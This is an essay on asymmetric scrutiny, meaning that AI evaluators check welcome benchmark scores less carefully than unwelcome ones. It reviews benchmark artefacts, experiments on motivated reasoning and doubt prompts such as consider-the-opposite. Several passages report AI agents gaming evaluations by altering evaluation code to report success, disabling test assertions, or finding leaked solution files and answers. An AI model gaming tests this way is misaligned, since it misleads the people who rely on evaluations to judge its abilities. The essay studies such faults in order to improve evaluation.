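# Structured doubt procedures for evaluators reviewing unexpectedly good AI results

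## What asymmetric scrutiny is and how it distorts results

Asymmetric scrutiny is the habit of checking a result more or less carefully depending on whether it is welcome. It can arise wherever people test things they care about, including in AI evaluation, where developers, government institutes and independent testers test AI systems on sets of tasks and publish the scores.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same test on two versions of a model. The older version scores 31%, well below what the evaluator had hoped for. The evaluator spends a day investigating, finds in the record of the model's actions that a software tool failed to load in a third of the tasks, fixes the tool and reruns the test. A week later the newer version scores 78%, and the evaluator puts the number in a report that afternoon without anyone checking the record. If somebody had left a file of answers in the test environment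 and the model had found it, the published score would partly reflect those answers.

An evaluator who looks for errors after a bad score but not after a good one has done nothing dishonest, and each decision looks defensible by itself. But over years, that evaluator will fix most of the faults that lower scores and leave many of the faults that raise them in published results.

### How an evaluation produces a number

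Many current evaluations test AI agents, systems that plan and act using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such an evaluation. A benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions. A language model chooses each step. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, prompts and feedback. A harness hosts and tracks the run and grades the results by, for example, matching a string, running software tests or using another model as a judge. Each task usually ends in a pass or a fail, and the headline score is often just the share of passes.

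*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides benchmark evaluation into four stages: building the tasks, observing the agent, scoring and reporting. Errors can enter at any stage. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery data. The record of a run may lack the screenshot needed to determine what happened. A scoring script may reject a correct answer, as happened in the web benchmark WebArena when an agent correctly listed five book recommendations. If a report gives only one success rate, readers cannot separate such cases from real failures.

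Some faults raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found answers to security challenges in online blogs, agents that read the future state of a codebase from its version history, and agents that altered the evaluation code to report success. Other faults, such as missing tools, overly strict grading tolerances, and refusals graded as inability, lower scores. In each case the score is at least partly an artefact, meaning a result of a fault in the test, the data or the scoring rather than of the property the evaluator set out to measure.

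Artefacts do not seem to be rare. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty scoring in seven, and weak reporting in all ten. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that artefacts can also be hard to see, because tasks, scripts and environment can each look reasonable in isolation and still fit together badly. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a comparison between two models that went wrong because the wordier model kept running into the harness's limit on output length. The limit's effect was not visible in the resulting number, and the same problem happened three more times within days of the repair.

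To find out, someone usually has to read the transcript, or log, which is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Transcripts run to thousands of steps and evaluators cannot read them all, so they have to choose what to read. That choice can introduce asymmetric scrutiny.

### Favourable results and unexpected results

A favourable result is one that the evaluator, or the evaluator's organisation, would like to be true. An unexpected result is one far from what the evaluator predicted, whether welcome or not. People often confuse the two because most of us expect roughly what we hope for. A disappointing surprise gives an evaluator two reasons to look for a fault, while a pleasant result that matches the forecast gives none. An unexpectedly good result is both favourable and unexpected, so surprise encourages the evaluator to keep checking while satisfaction encourages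 them to stop. It takes a careful experiment to separate these effects and determine which is stronger. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) found that job applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch a coding error when it led to an unexpected result, but this finding concerns expectation and largely leaves desire aside.

An artefact can look like a large improvement. Kohavi (2012) reports that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements. Bing judged its progress by share and revenue, and the broken version appeared to do very well on both.

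*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, gives an example of the opposite surprise. A model did worse than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, so the evaluators opened some transcripts. They found the agent declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. The low score was surprising enough to prompt a check, but it is unclear whether it was also unwelcome, because evaluators may not want a model to do well on a test of hacking ability.

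A developer generally wants high capability scores and low rates of misbehaviour. On tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, it wants low scores because they support the case for release. Errors that make a model look weaker than it is therefore favour the developer on these tests. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic present such tests as evidence of safety without explaining why the scores, which often look strong, should reassure anyone.

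Critics of AI also get results that favour their view. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the reasoning models of the time collapsed on harder puzzles, a finding that sceptics would have welcomed. One puzzle asked the models to ferry pairs of people across a river in a boat that held three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that this puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so part of the reported collapse came from unsolvable cases. The original team replied by restricting the analysis to smaller cases and noting that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. If that is right, the collapse was real but the unsolvable cases exaggerated it.

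There is a similar dispute over tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, calling the methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines", and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind accusing most such papers of relying on cherry-picked results. A researcher who has set out to find misbehaviour may welcome an alarming result. Calling a fault flattering therefore makes little sense without saying whom it flatters. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI audits, asks auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest and how they are paid, which would at least let a reader guess what result the auditor hoped for.

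### Why careful people check unevenly

Psychologists have two overlapping accounts of the habit. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes that bias as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". Someone with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a lawyer, who does so on purpose. Nickerson separates a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they test one-sidedly even though they have no stake in the answer.

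The unmotivated form can be described with the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), which is the chance of seeing an observation D if a hypothesis H is true, divided by the chance of seeing D if H is false. The higher the ratio, the more strongly D supports H over its denial. When the ratio is close to 1, D is almost no evidence either way. Nickerson reviews evidence that people often attend to the numerator and neglect the denominator. An evaluator who sees a high score may think, correctly, that a better model would have produced it, and never ask how often a broken grader would have produced it too.

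In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach whatever conclusion is right, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular one. People with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without realising that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. The justification still has to be plausible, and people do accept unwelcome conclusions when the evidence is strong.

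On this account, wanting a high score usually affects evaluators before they see a fault, by influencing which explanations come to mind and when the search feels finished, rather than by making them deny an obvious fault. For example, an evaluator might recall after a bad score that tools sometimes fail to load, but after a good score that the new training method looked promising. Both thoughts are reasonable, but the evaluator spends a day reading transcripts only after the bad score.

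Telling people to be careful may not be enough. Kunda reviews studies in which accuracy goals did reduce bias, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling people they would have to justify a judgement helped only if they were told before they saw the information. Kunda also suspected that a strong wish to be accurate might sometimes deepen the bias in people who also want a particular answer, because thinking harder produces better justifications. Nobody had properly tested this when Kunda wrote. Both points are reasons to ask what a procedure makes reviewers think about, and when. Kunda also concedes that many of the studies don't separate desire from expectation, since people who want different things often already believed different things.

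### How uneven checking shifts an average

A hypothetical example shows how asymmetric scrutiny biases results. Suppose 100 evaluations each have one fault, and a high score is the favourable result. Half the faults inflate the score by 10 points and half deflate it by 10. Reviewers catch and fully repair 40% of the inflating faults and 80% of the deflating ones, which leaves 30 inflating faults and 10 deflating ones. The remaining errors total 30 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 200 points, an average of +2 points across the 100 evaluations.

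If the reviewers learn to catch 80% of inflating faults too, ten faults of each kind remain and the average error is zero. If they instead become more thorough and catch half of the faults of each kind that they used to miss, 15 inflating faults and 5 deflating ones remain. The average error halves to +1 point, but inflating faults still outnumber deflating ones by three to one.

Two measures distinguish these outcomes. The detection rate is the share of all real errors that a review catches. The scrutiny gap is the detection rate for errors that make a result look bad minus the detection rate for errors that make it look good.

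| Catch rate, inflating / deflating | Faults left, inflating / deflating | Detection rate | Scrutiny gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 80% | 30 / 10 | 60% | 40 points | +2 |
| 80% / 80% | 10 / 10 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% / 90% | 15 / 5 | 80% | 20 points | +1 |
| 40% / 40% | 30 / 30 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Both reforms reach a detection rate of 80%, but only one removes the bias. They would look equal in a trial that counted only the errors caught. The bottom row shows the opposite problem. If reviewers become equally careless about everything, the gap closes and the average is correct, but 60 of the 100 scores are wrong.

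In this model, the average error equals the size of a fault times the scrutiny gap, divided by two, and collecting more evaluations does not shrink it. Ferman and Finamor make the general point that errors add scatter to a body of research when people catch them regardless of the result, but add bias when people catch them selectively.

The formula assumes that inflating and deflating faults are equally common, but in AI evaluation they may not be. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that models may exploit loopholes to score highly, for instance by disabling test assertions or finding solution files. A system rewarded in training for passing tests has some tendency to find faults that help it pass. If 70 of the 100 faults were inflating, catching 80% of each kind would leave 14 inflating faults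 and 6 deflating ones, for an average error of +0.8, so even-handed checking would reduce the bias but not remove it.

Some published audits mainly examine failures. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The checker had rejected good work in 16 runs, and the task itself was broken in 7. They sampled no passes, so, as they note, their audit cannot estimate how many passes were undeserved. Kirgis and colleagues began their study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, with tasks that agents almost never completed. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that models completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

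Practical advice often has the same slant. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) tells evaluators to treat a 0% pass rate over many trials as a red flag for a broken task or grader. That is good advice, but a 100% pass rate can also come from a grader that accepts anything. The International Network's guidance recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", though it also proposes automated scans for cheating. Dubois and colleagues are more even-handed, suggesting that evaluators sample passes as well as failures and look at successes that took suspiciously few steps.

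Measuring a scrutiny gap would require counting the known errors in each direction and how many of them reviewers caught, which none of this does. Reviewers also have a legitimate reason to start with failures, since a task that no system can do is quite likely to be broken.

### When unequal checking is justified

Not all uneven checking is a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests many small changes to a model. Of every 100 changes, 2 truly produce a large jump in the score and 5 produce one through a fault. The evaluator will see 7 large jumps, 5 of them artefacts. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

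P(artefact | large jump) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.71

A large jump is an artefact about 71% of the time, even though such a fault affects only one change in twenty. An hour spent checking large jumps may well find more errors than an hour spent on the 93 unremarkable results. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, takes the same attitude to experiments that compare two versions of a product, citing Twyman's law, the rule of thumb that interesting-looking figures are usually wrong. Kunda likewise allows that people who believe they have high ability in some area are justified in doubting a test that shows otherwise.

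Surprising results can be worth investigating even when nobody much cares about the outcome. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a guide for computing researchers, describes a case where measurements on graphics chips varied more than expected. The raw data showed that programs ran more slowly late in a batch. The chips were heating up, and an automatic setting that nobody had switched off was slowing them down.

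The calculation doesn't depend on what the evaluator wants, so with the same two rates, a large fall in the score would also be an artefact 71% of the time. The rates may differ, because engineers make changes in order to improve a model and true collapses are rare. If only 1 change in 200 truly causes a large fall, while faults still cause a large fall in 5 of every 100, then about 91% of large falls are artefacts, and they deserve closer scrutiny than jumps. But the evaluator could have written down that expectation before the run, and it doesn't lower the 71% for the jump.

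The harm a mistake could do can also justify unequal checking. On a dangerous-capability test, a falsely low score might help an unsafe model reach the public, so low scores there call for extra care even when evaluators are relieved to see them. A result deserves more checking if it is surprising or the stakes are high, but it doesn't deserve less because it is welcome.

More checking can also lead reviewers to discard or discount sound results. The third measure, the false rejection rate, is the share of sound results wrongly rejected in this way. A reviewer who threw out every large jump in the example would catch all 5 artefacts but lose both real improvements. A better check might catch 4 of the 5 artefacts and keep both real improvements, though one of the three remaining jumps would still be false.

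### Three procedures

Evaluators have few settled rules. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about draft guidance, describes consistent practices for sound AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In some sciences, researchers use blind analysis, making every analysis choice before they can see the result. The procedures below are for reviewers who already know the result.

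A scripted doubt prompt is a fixed question that a reviewer must answer before accepting a result, such as "What would I have checked if this had come out the other way?" In the most studied version, consider-the-opposite, people imagine the evidence or outcome reversed and judge it again.

In a premortem, a group assumes that a plan or conclusion has already failed and writes down why. Before publishing a high score, an evaluation team would assume that the score had turned out to be an artefact and list the faults that could have produced it.

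Assigned dissent, or devil's advocacy, gives someone the role of arguing against the group's conclusion. Unlike an authentic dissenter, who holds the opposing view, this person may privately agree with the group.

A team also has to decide which results should trigger a procedure. If reviewers apply it to every result and it helps them equally with favourable and unfavourable ones, the detection rate will rise but much of the scrutiny gap may remain, as in the 70% / 90% row of the table. If they apply it only to favourable results, it could close the gap faster, but the false rejections would then also fall on favourable results.

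## Experiments on whether people check welcome results less

Psychologists have mostly studied uneven checking by giving people medical results about themselves, because nearly everyone wants to be healthy and the experimenter therefore knows in advance which result is welcome. These studies did not count errors. More recently, two economists planted an error in a data set and counted how many people found it, but they varied what people expected rather than what they wanted.

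### Medical tests with a welcome and an unwelcome answer

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. According to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people hoping for green waited a lot longer before they accepted the result.

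In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of information one at a time, and they could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. The information was damning. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked the student kept going. Both experiments concern when people stop searching. Kunda traces research on careful reasoning back to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people decide how good an option has to be and stop looking once they find one that good. Ditto and Lopez's subjects seem to have set a lower threshold for the answer they wanted.

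The strip in the saliva experiment had no correct reading, so nobody could catch an error. The experiment therefore shows uneven effort, which may or may not lead to uneven detection of errors. Ditto and several colleagues came closer to testing detection in 1998. According to Renner's *Biased Reasoning*, they varied what they told people about the quality of the enzyme test. People who received bad news trusted it less when the test was described as poor, while people who received good news accepted it either way. Bad news from a test described as good was about as convincing as good news.

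The last of these findings fits poorly with the idea that people simply deny what they dislike. Ditto and his colleagues proposed that people pay attention to bad news and think about it carefully, but give good news only a quick look. If so, the people who got bad news were reasoning fairly well, and those who got good news missed something. A procedure for evaluators would then need to get them to check good scores as carefully as they already check bad ones.

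### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

In 1991, the Cornell psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan point out in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that these standards are unequal. The answer to the first question is nearly always yes, because almost any claim has some supporting evidence, while the answer to the second is often no, because almost any evidence has some flaw.

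Dawson and her colleagues tested the idea with a logic puzzle that only about 20% of people solve in a typical study. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, you have to turn over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break it. People tend to pick the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back, and to leave out the 7.

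The researchers first gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, which sorted them clearly into high and low scorers. Each student then received, at random, one of two hypotheses about a group of monks and rabbis: that everyone with high scores had died early, or that everyone with low scores had. Each of four cards represented one of these men, with his score (high or low) on one side and his death (early or late) on the other. The students chose two cards to turn over. For about half of the students, the hypothesis implied that people like themselves die young.

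Of the 24 students whose own type was under threat, 11 (46%) chose the right cards, compared with 2 of the 20 others (10%). With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. Nearly everyone in both groups picked the obvious card. The threatened students did better because more of them also picked the card for a man who had died late, which could prove the hypothesis wrong. A second experiment, in which the unwelcome claim was an offensive stereotype about the participants' own group, produced a similar advantage.

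A general wish to be right helps much less. Dawson and colleagues review earlier studies in which offering people money barely improved their performance on the puzzle, and telling them to look for counterexamples improved it modestly. In one study, instructions combined with a reason to suspect the rule raised the success rate to about 35%. These results are only loosely comparable with Dawson's, partly because Dawson's students knew that they needed exactly two cards, which makes the puzzle easier. Still, those students could presumably have found the right card for either hypothesis, and most looked for it only when they wanted the hypothesis to be false. Prompts such as consider-the-opposite are meant to start that search in people who welcome the result.

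Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of consumer choices and found no tendency for people to look for information that supported the option they were leaning towards. They regard this bias as well established only after people have decided. People also care much less about a mild preference between two products than about a threat of early death. How close an evaluator is to either case probably depends on how far the team has already committed itself, for instance by telling its managers that a new training method works.

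### Whether expectation explains the pattern

Most healthy people expect good news from a medical test, so a difference in how they treat good and bad news could come from what they want or what they expect. Some researchers argue that people are right to doubt a result more when it contradicts what they had reason to believe.

Invented numbers show how far this argument can go. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time, whichever condition a person is in. The chance that a result is right is then:

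P(right | bad news) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32

P(right | good news) = 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.005) ≈ 0.99

Someone with no preference between the results would accept the good one but ask for a second test after the bad one. The arithmetic also explains part of what Ditto and his colleagues found in 1998. If the test is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that good news is right falls only from 99% to 98%, while the chance that bad news is right falls from 32% to 11%. A person with good news loses little by ignoring the quality of the test. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why Ditto's subjects accepted good news and bad news from the better test about equally, since on these numbers the bad news still deserves far more doubt.

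Another challenge comes from a review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, who found little evidence that wanting an outcome in itself makes people think it more likely. This is a reason for caution about broad claims that people believe what they want to be true, but forecasting a result is different from checking it. An evaluator could predict next week's score without any optimism and still stop looking for faults when the score came in high.

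The dispute affects whether unexpectedly good results need a special review procedure. If people check results mainly because they are surprised, they should already scrutinize these results closely, and the errors they miss will be in results that matched the forecast. If wanting a result matters more than being surprised by it, unexpectedly good results are also at risk of going unchecked, and a rule requiring reviewers to recheck every surprising number would catch errors they would otherwise miss.

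### Good news that people did not expect

Some people expect bad news, which allows the two explanations to come apart. Renner analysed 590 people who came to a cholesterol screening in Berlin and returned for another six months later. Before each test they stated what level they expected. Staff then measured their cholesterol and told them the real figure, with 200 mg/dl or less counting as good news. Afterwards the participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how unlikely it was that the result was inaccurate or a passing fluctuation. Higher numbers mean more trust. At the first screening the averages were:

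| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Unexpected | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Only the 5.2, from people who got a high reading they had not expected, differed significantly from the rest. People who had expected a high reading trusted it about as much as others trusted a low one, so bad news alone did not provoke doubt. Surprise alone did not provoke much doubt either, since people who got unexpected good news believed it.

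That is hard to explain by expectation alone, especially given how accurate the participants' forecasts were. At the first screening, 79% of those who expected bad news received it, while only 44% of those who expected good news received good news. The pessimists therefore had better reason to trust their forecasts over the test, yet they accepted a conflicting result more readily than the optimists did. Wanting good news seems a more likely explanation. However, optimists and pessimists may differ in other ways, and some pessimists may have been bracing themselves for bad news they didn't really expect.

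At the second screening, participants could compare the new reading with an earlier one. For 111 of the 590, the two readings fell in different categories. When the readings agreed, people trusted the second one whether it was good, bad, expected or surprising. When the readings disagreed, people who got bad news or unexpected good news became doubtful, but people who got good news they had expected trusted it just as much as if the readings had agreed.

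A change of diet could explain this last group. Someone who gets a bad reading in spring and expects a good one in autumn may have eaten better over the summer, and so have no reason to doubt the change. Renner checked this. Among people who got good news at the second screening, 31% of those who had expected it said they had changed their diet, against 39% of those who had not expected it. Reported diet changes made no significant difference to how much people trusted the result. But only 45 people received unexpected good news at the second screening, and only some of them had a conflicting first reading.

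The two screenings suggest that surprise makes people notice evidence against a welcome result, but only if that evidence is already in front of them. For an AI evaluation team, such evidence might be a flat score on a closely related benchmark. A team that has this score may well investigate an unexpected jump, while a team with only the one benchmark may accept it. The flat score might not trouble a team that had forecast the jump. This extrapolates from patients to evaluators, and Renner suspects that people examine surprising good news carefully only when false reassurance would seriously harm them.

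A later study adds random assignment. Gamp and Renner (2016), in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback*, invented a fatigue syndrome, asked people how likely they were to develop it, and then randomly assigned them to be told that their risk was 28% or 38%. In the first of two experiments, 87 people received the lower figure. Those who had expected a risk higher than 28% then rated their own risk at 4.2 on a 10-point scale, compared with 2.6 for those who had expected a lower one. In the second experiment, the people who had expected worse thought they were more at risk than their peers, despite the good news.

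This need not reflect scepticism about surprising good news, because people who start with a high estimate and revise it partway will end up above people who started low, whether or not they doubt the test. Gamp and Renner randomly assigned the results but not the expectations. Their study mainly shows that good news may fail to persuade people who had expected worse. That doesn't mean they would check it more, since an evaluator can remain unpersuaded by a score without opening any transcripts.

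Renner's participants likewise reported how much they trusted a result but did not act to check it. Their answers come closest to measuring false rejection, the third measure that matters here. The readings were real, so some of the people who doubted them were presumably discounting sound results, but nobody repeated the tests to find out how many.

### A coding error in a job application

Ferman and Finamor counted errors in an experiment built into the recruitment of research assistants and fellows at the World Bank in 2024 and 2025. Applicants had to analyse a data set as part of the screening. Of those who started the task, 1,036 agreed to share their answers for research. Most had a master's degree or were studying for one.

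The applicants first formed their expectations by reading the results of six real trials of programmes that matched teaching to each pupil's level. All six had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar, fictional programme, and more than 87% gave a figure in that range.

Next the applicants received data on pupils in two states and estimated the programme's effect in each state in turn. The data set recorded missing test scores as 99. Applicants could find this in the data dictionary, the file that lists what each value means. Anyone who left the 99s in got a wrong answer. With the 99s removed, the programme had almost no effect in either state.

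Ferman and Finamor arranged the data so that the same mistake produced a clear positive effect in one state and a clear negative effect in the other. They assigned the order at random, so one group saw the expected wrong result first and the other saw the unexpected one first. Applicants could revise everything at the end, which kept the recruitment fair, but the researchers analysed the answers given before revising.

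The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown in an earlier question that they could run a regression, the standard method for estimating such an effect. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published estimates.

| | Expected result first | Unexpected result first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate in the first state | +0.149 | −0.160 |
| Caught the error there | 7.8% | about 8.8% |
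| Wrong estimate in the second state | −0.160 | +0.149 |
| Caught it only there | about 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Missed it both times | about 90% | about 91% |

Before collecting the data, Ferman and Finamor committed to comparing the two groups at the first state. The difference was 1.03 percentage points (p = 0.61). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true effect, so this result is not evidence of one. Their analysis plan reports a larger difference of 6.7 points in a pilot with 247 candidates, though it was not statistically significant either (p = 0.107). The main experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points, but not one of 1 point.

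The more favourable estimate comes from the second state, which the researchers thought of using only after running the experiment. They reason that some applicants always catch the error, some never do, a third type catches it only on seeing an unexpected result, and a fourth only on noticing that the two states contradict each other. Of the people who miss the error in the first state, those who saw the expected result first now see the unexpected one, so the third and fourth types both catch the error. In the other group, the third type has already caught it, so only the fourth type catches it now. The difference between the groups isolates the third type, whose checking depends on the result.

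This second comparison gives 1.46 points (p = 0.06). Ferman and Finamor averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and got 1.41 points (p = 0.051). That is an 18% increase over the 7.8% who caught the error anyway, which their summary reports as "almost 20%". The preregistered estimate contributes only about an eighth of the average. The rest comes from the second comparison, which depends on very few people. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly eight applicants in one group and two in the other caught the error for the first time in the second state. The calculation also assumes that a contradiction between the states is equally noticeable in either order.

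Skill did not protect people from checking expected results less carefully. Applicants who scored above the median on the opening questions caught the error more often than those who scored below it, 9.6% against 3.9% when the wrong result was the expected one. But the gap in catch rates between unexpected and expected results was, if anything, larger among the higher scorers, at 1.4 percentage points against 0.6, though this difference could easily be chance.

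The applicants had no stake in a fictional teaching programme and presumably wanted only to get the right answer and the job. The researchers conjecture that favourable results would escape scrutiny in the same way. They give the example of a placebo test, in which a researcher runs an analysis where no effect should exist. The researcher both expects and wants to find nothing, and may take a null result caused by a bug as proof that the method works. The conjecture is plausible, but their data can't test it. The experiment also can't show how often extra suspicion would lead people to throw out sound work, because no applicant was given a surprising result that was correct.

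### The gap and the general failure to check

Suppose reviewers with these applicants' habits faced 100 errors of this kind, 50 producing an expected result and 50 an unexpected one. They would miss about 46 of the first 50 and about 45 of the second. If every error shifted its estimate by 0.15 standard deviations, the average of all 100 estimates would be off by only about 0.001, because the missed errors would nearly cancel. Most individual estimates would still be badly wrong. Raising the detection rate for expected results to match the rate for unexpected ones would catch less than one more error. Doubling both rates would catch about eight more.

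These proportions may not hold for people with something at stake. The 36-point difference among Dawson's students suggests that strongly wanting a claim to be false can change how people test it. But their task was a logic puzzle rather than an audit, and no experiment here has counted the errors that professionals miss in results they want to be true. Applicants taking a recruitment test may also check less than an evaluation team would before publishing.

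But the gap could have been large even with a low detection rate. After six positive trials and a positive forecast, a negative estimate could have led half the applicants to check the data dictionary again. Instead, most of them reported that the programme had lowered pupils' test scores and went on to the next question.

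## Experiments on scripted doubt prompts and on training

A scripted doubt prompt is meant to make people go back and look, which most of Ferman and Finamor's applicants never did. The best-known version, consider-the-opposite, is more than forty years old. Its original wording is close to what an AI evaluator would need, but psychologists have since used the name for prompts that require something rather different, and those later experiments have had mixed results.

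### The original instruction

*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes earlier work by psychologists on people with strong views for or against the death penalty. Both groups read research that seemed to favour keeping it and research that seemed to favour abolishing it. Each group thought better of the research it agreed with, and its views became more extreme even after it read evidence for the other side. The psychologists called this biased assimilation.

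Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the experiment with two kinds of instruction. They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think like a fair-minded judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they "would have made the same high or low evaluations" if "exactly the same study" had "produced results on the other side of the issue". For example, someone who had just read that executions lower the murder rate would reconsider the study's method as if it had found the reverse.

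Stafford reports that people who received the appeal to fairness were as biased as the participants in the original experiment. People who considered the opposite did not rate the studies they agreed with as better, and their views did not become more extreme.

This experiment comes closer than any other on a doubt prompt to measuring the scrutiny gap. The participants judged research with welcome and unwelcome results, and the prompt removed the difference between their judgements. But they were rating quality, not looking for a planted flaw, so equal ratings could mean that they had become stricter with the studies they liked or more lenient with the ones they disliked. Only greater strictness would help an evaluation team, because greater leniency would close the gap by making reviewers equally careless with both kinds of result.

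Lord and colleagues attribute several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure they credit Francis Bacon with noticing first. On this account, the prompt works by bringing a neglected possibility to mind. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, supported the idea. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also produced the effect, without any explicit instruction. The prompt and the materials both corrected bias better than the appeal to fairness did. Lord and colleagues call that appeal the more "demand-laden" of the instructions, meaning that it made plainer what the experimenter hoped to see. If participants had only been trying to please the experimenter, the appeal should have worked at least as well.

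Stafford concludes that people wanted the truth but lacked a method for finding it, which may be too generous. In Kunda's terms, an instruction to be fair adds an accuracy goal but doesn't remove a directional one. A supporter of the death penalty could try to be fair, still want the evidence to come out a certain way, and think of objections more easily when a study is unwelcome. The prompt might help such a person too, because most people know what they would have said about a study they disliked. The prompt's success therefore doesn't show whether the bias came from desire or from lack of imagination.

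*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations of why the prompt works. People who have two opposing possibilities in mind may split the difference between them, or they may feel less certain and choose answers closer to the middle of the scale. Either would make judgements look less biased even if nobody had examined the evidence more carefully.

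The difference matters when the job is to find faults. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that each of ten scores is sound, but three are artefacts. A prompt to consider the opposite case lowers the reviewer's confidence in each score to 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. That matches the share of scores that are sound, but the reviewer has found none of the three artefacts and is now less confident in the seven good results.

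### When people run out of reasons

The original prompt requires people to reverse one result and look again. Many later versions have them list reasons why they might be wrong, and the length of the list matters. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied this effect in *When Debiasing Backfires*, using hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was likely all along.

Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and a control group learned nothing about the outcome. The researchers asked some of those who knew the outcome to list 2 ways the other side could have won, and others to list 10. In a second experiment, they added a group who knew the outcome but listed nothing. The figures below show how likely the students thought the outcome they had read about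 was. In the first experiment, students rated the losing side's chances, so the figure is 100% minus their rating. The control group rated a victory for one side or the other.

| | First experiment, 56 students | Second experiment, 79 students |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 45% | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | not included | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for 2 reasons | 55% | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for 10 reasons | 76% | 68% |

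In the second experiment, knowing who won raised students' estimates of how likely that outcome had been by about 10 percentage points. The increase was about 20 points among students who tried to think of ten reasons why it might have gone the other way. They produced nearly nine reasons each on average, far more than the students who stopped at two, yet they were more convinced that the outcome had been likely.

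Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. A person who struggles to think of a seventh reason may conclude that there aren't many. Students rated listing ten reasons much harder than listing two, and the harder they found the task, the more probable they thought the actual outcome was (a correlation of 0.78).

The two-reason version did no harm, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped. The 54% in the second experiment is between the control group's 48% and the 58% of those who listed nothing, and it doesn't differ significantly from either. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

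A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, had people list either 4 or 12 ways in which the 2000 US presidential election or a game of college football could have ended otherwise. The longer list again increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

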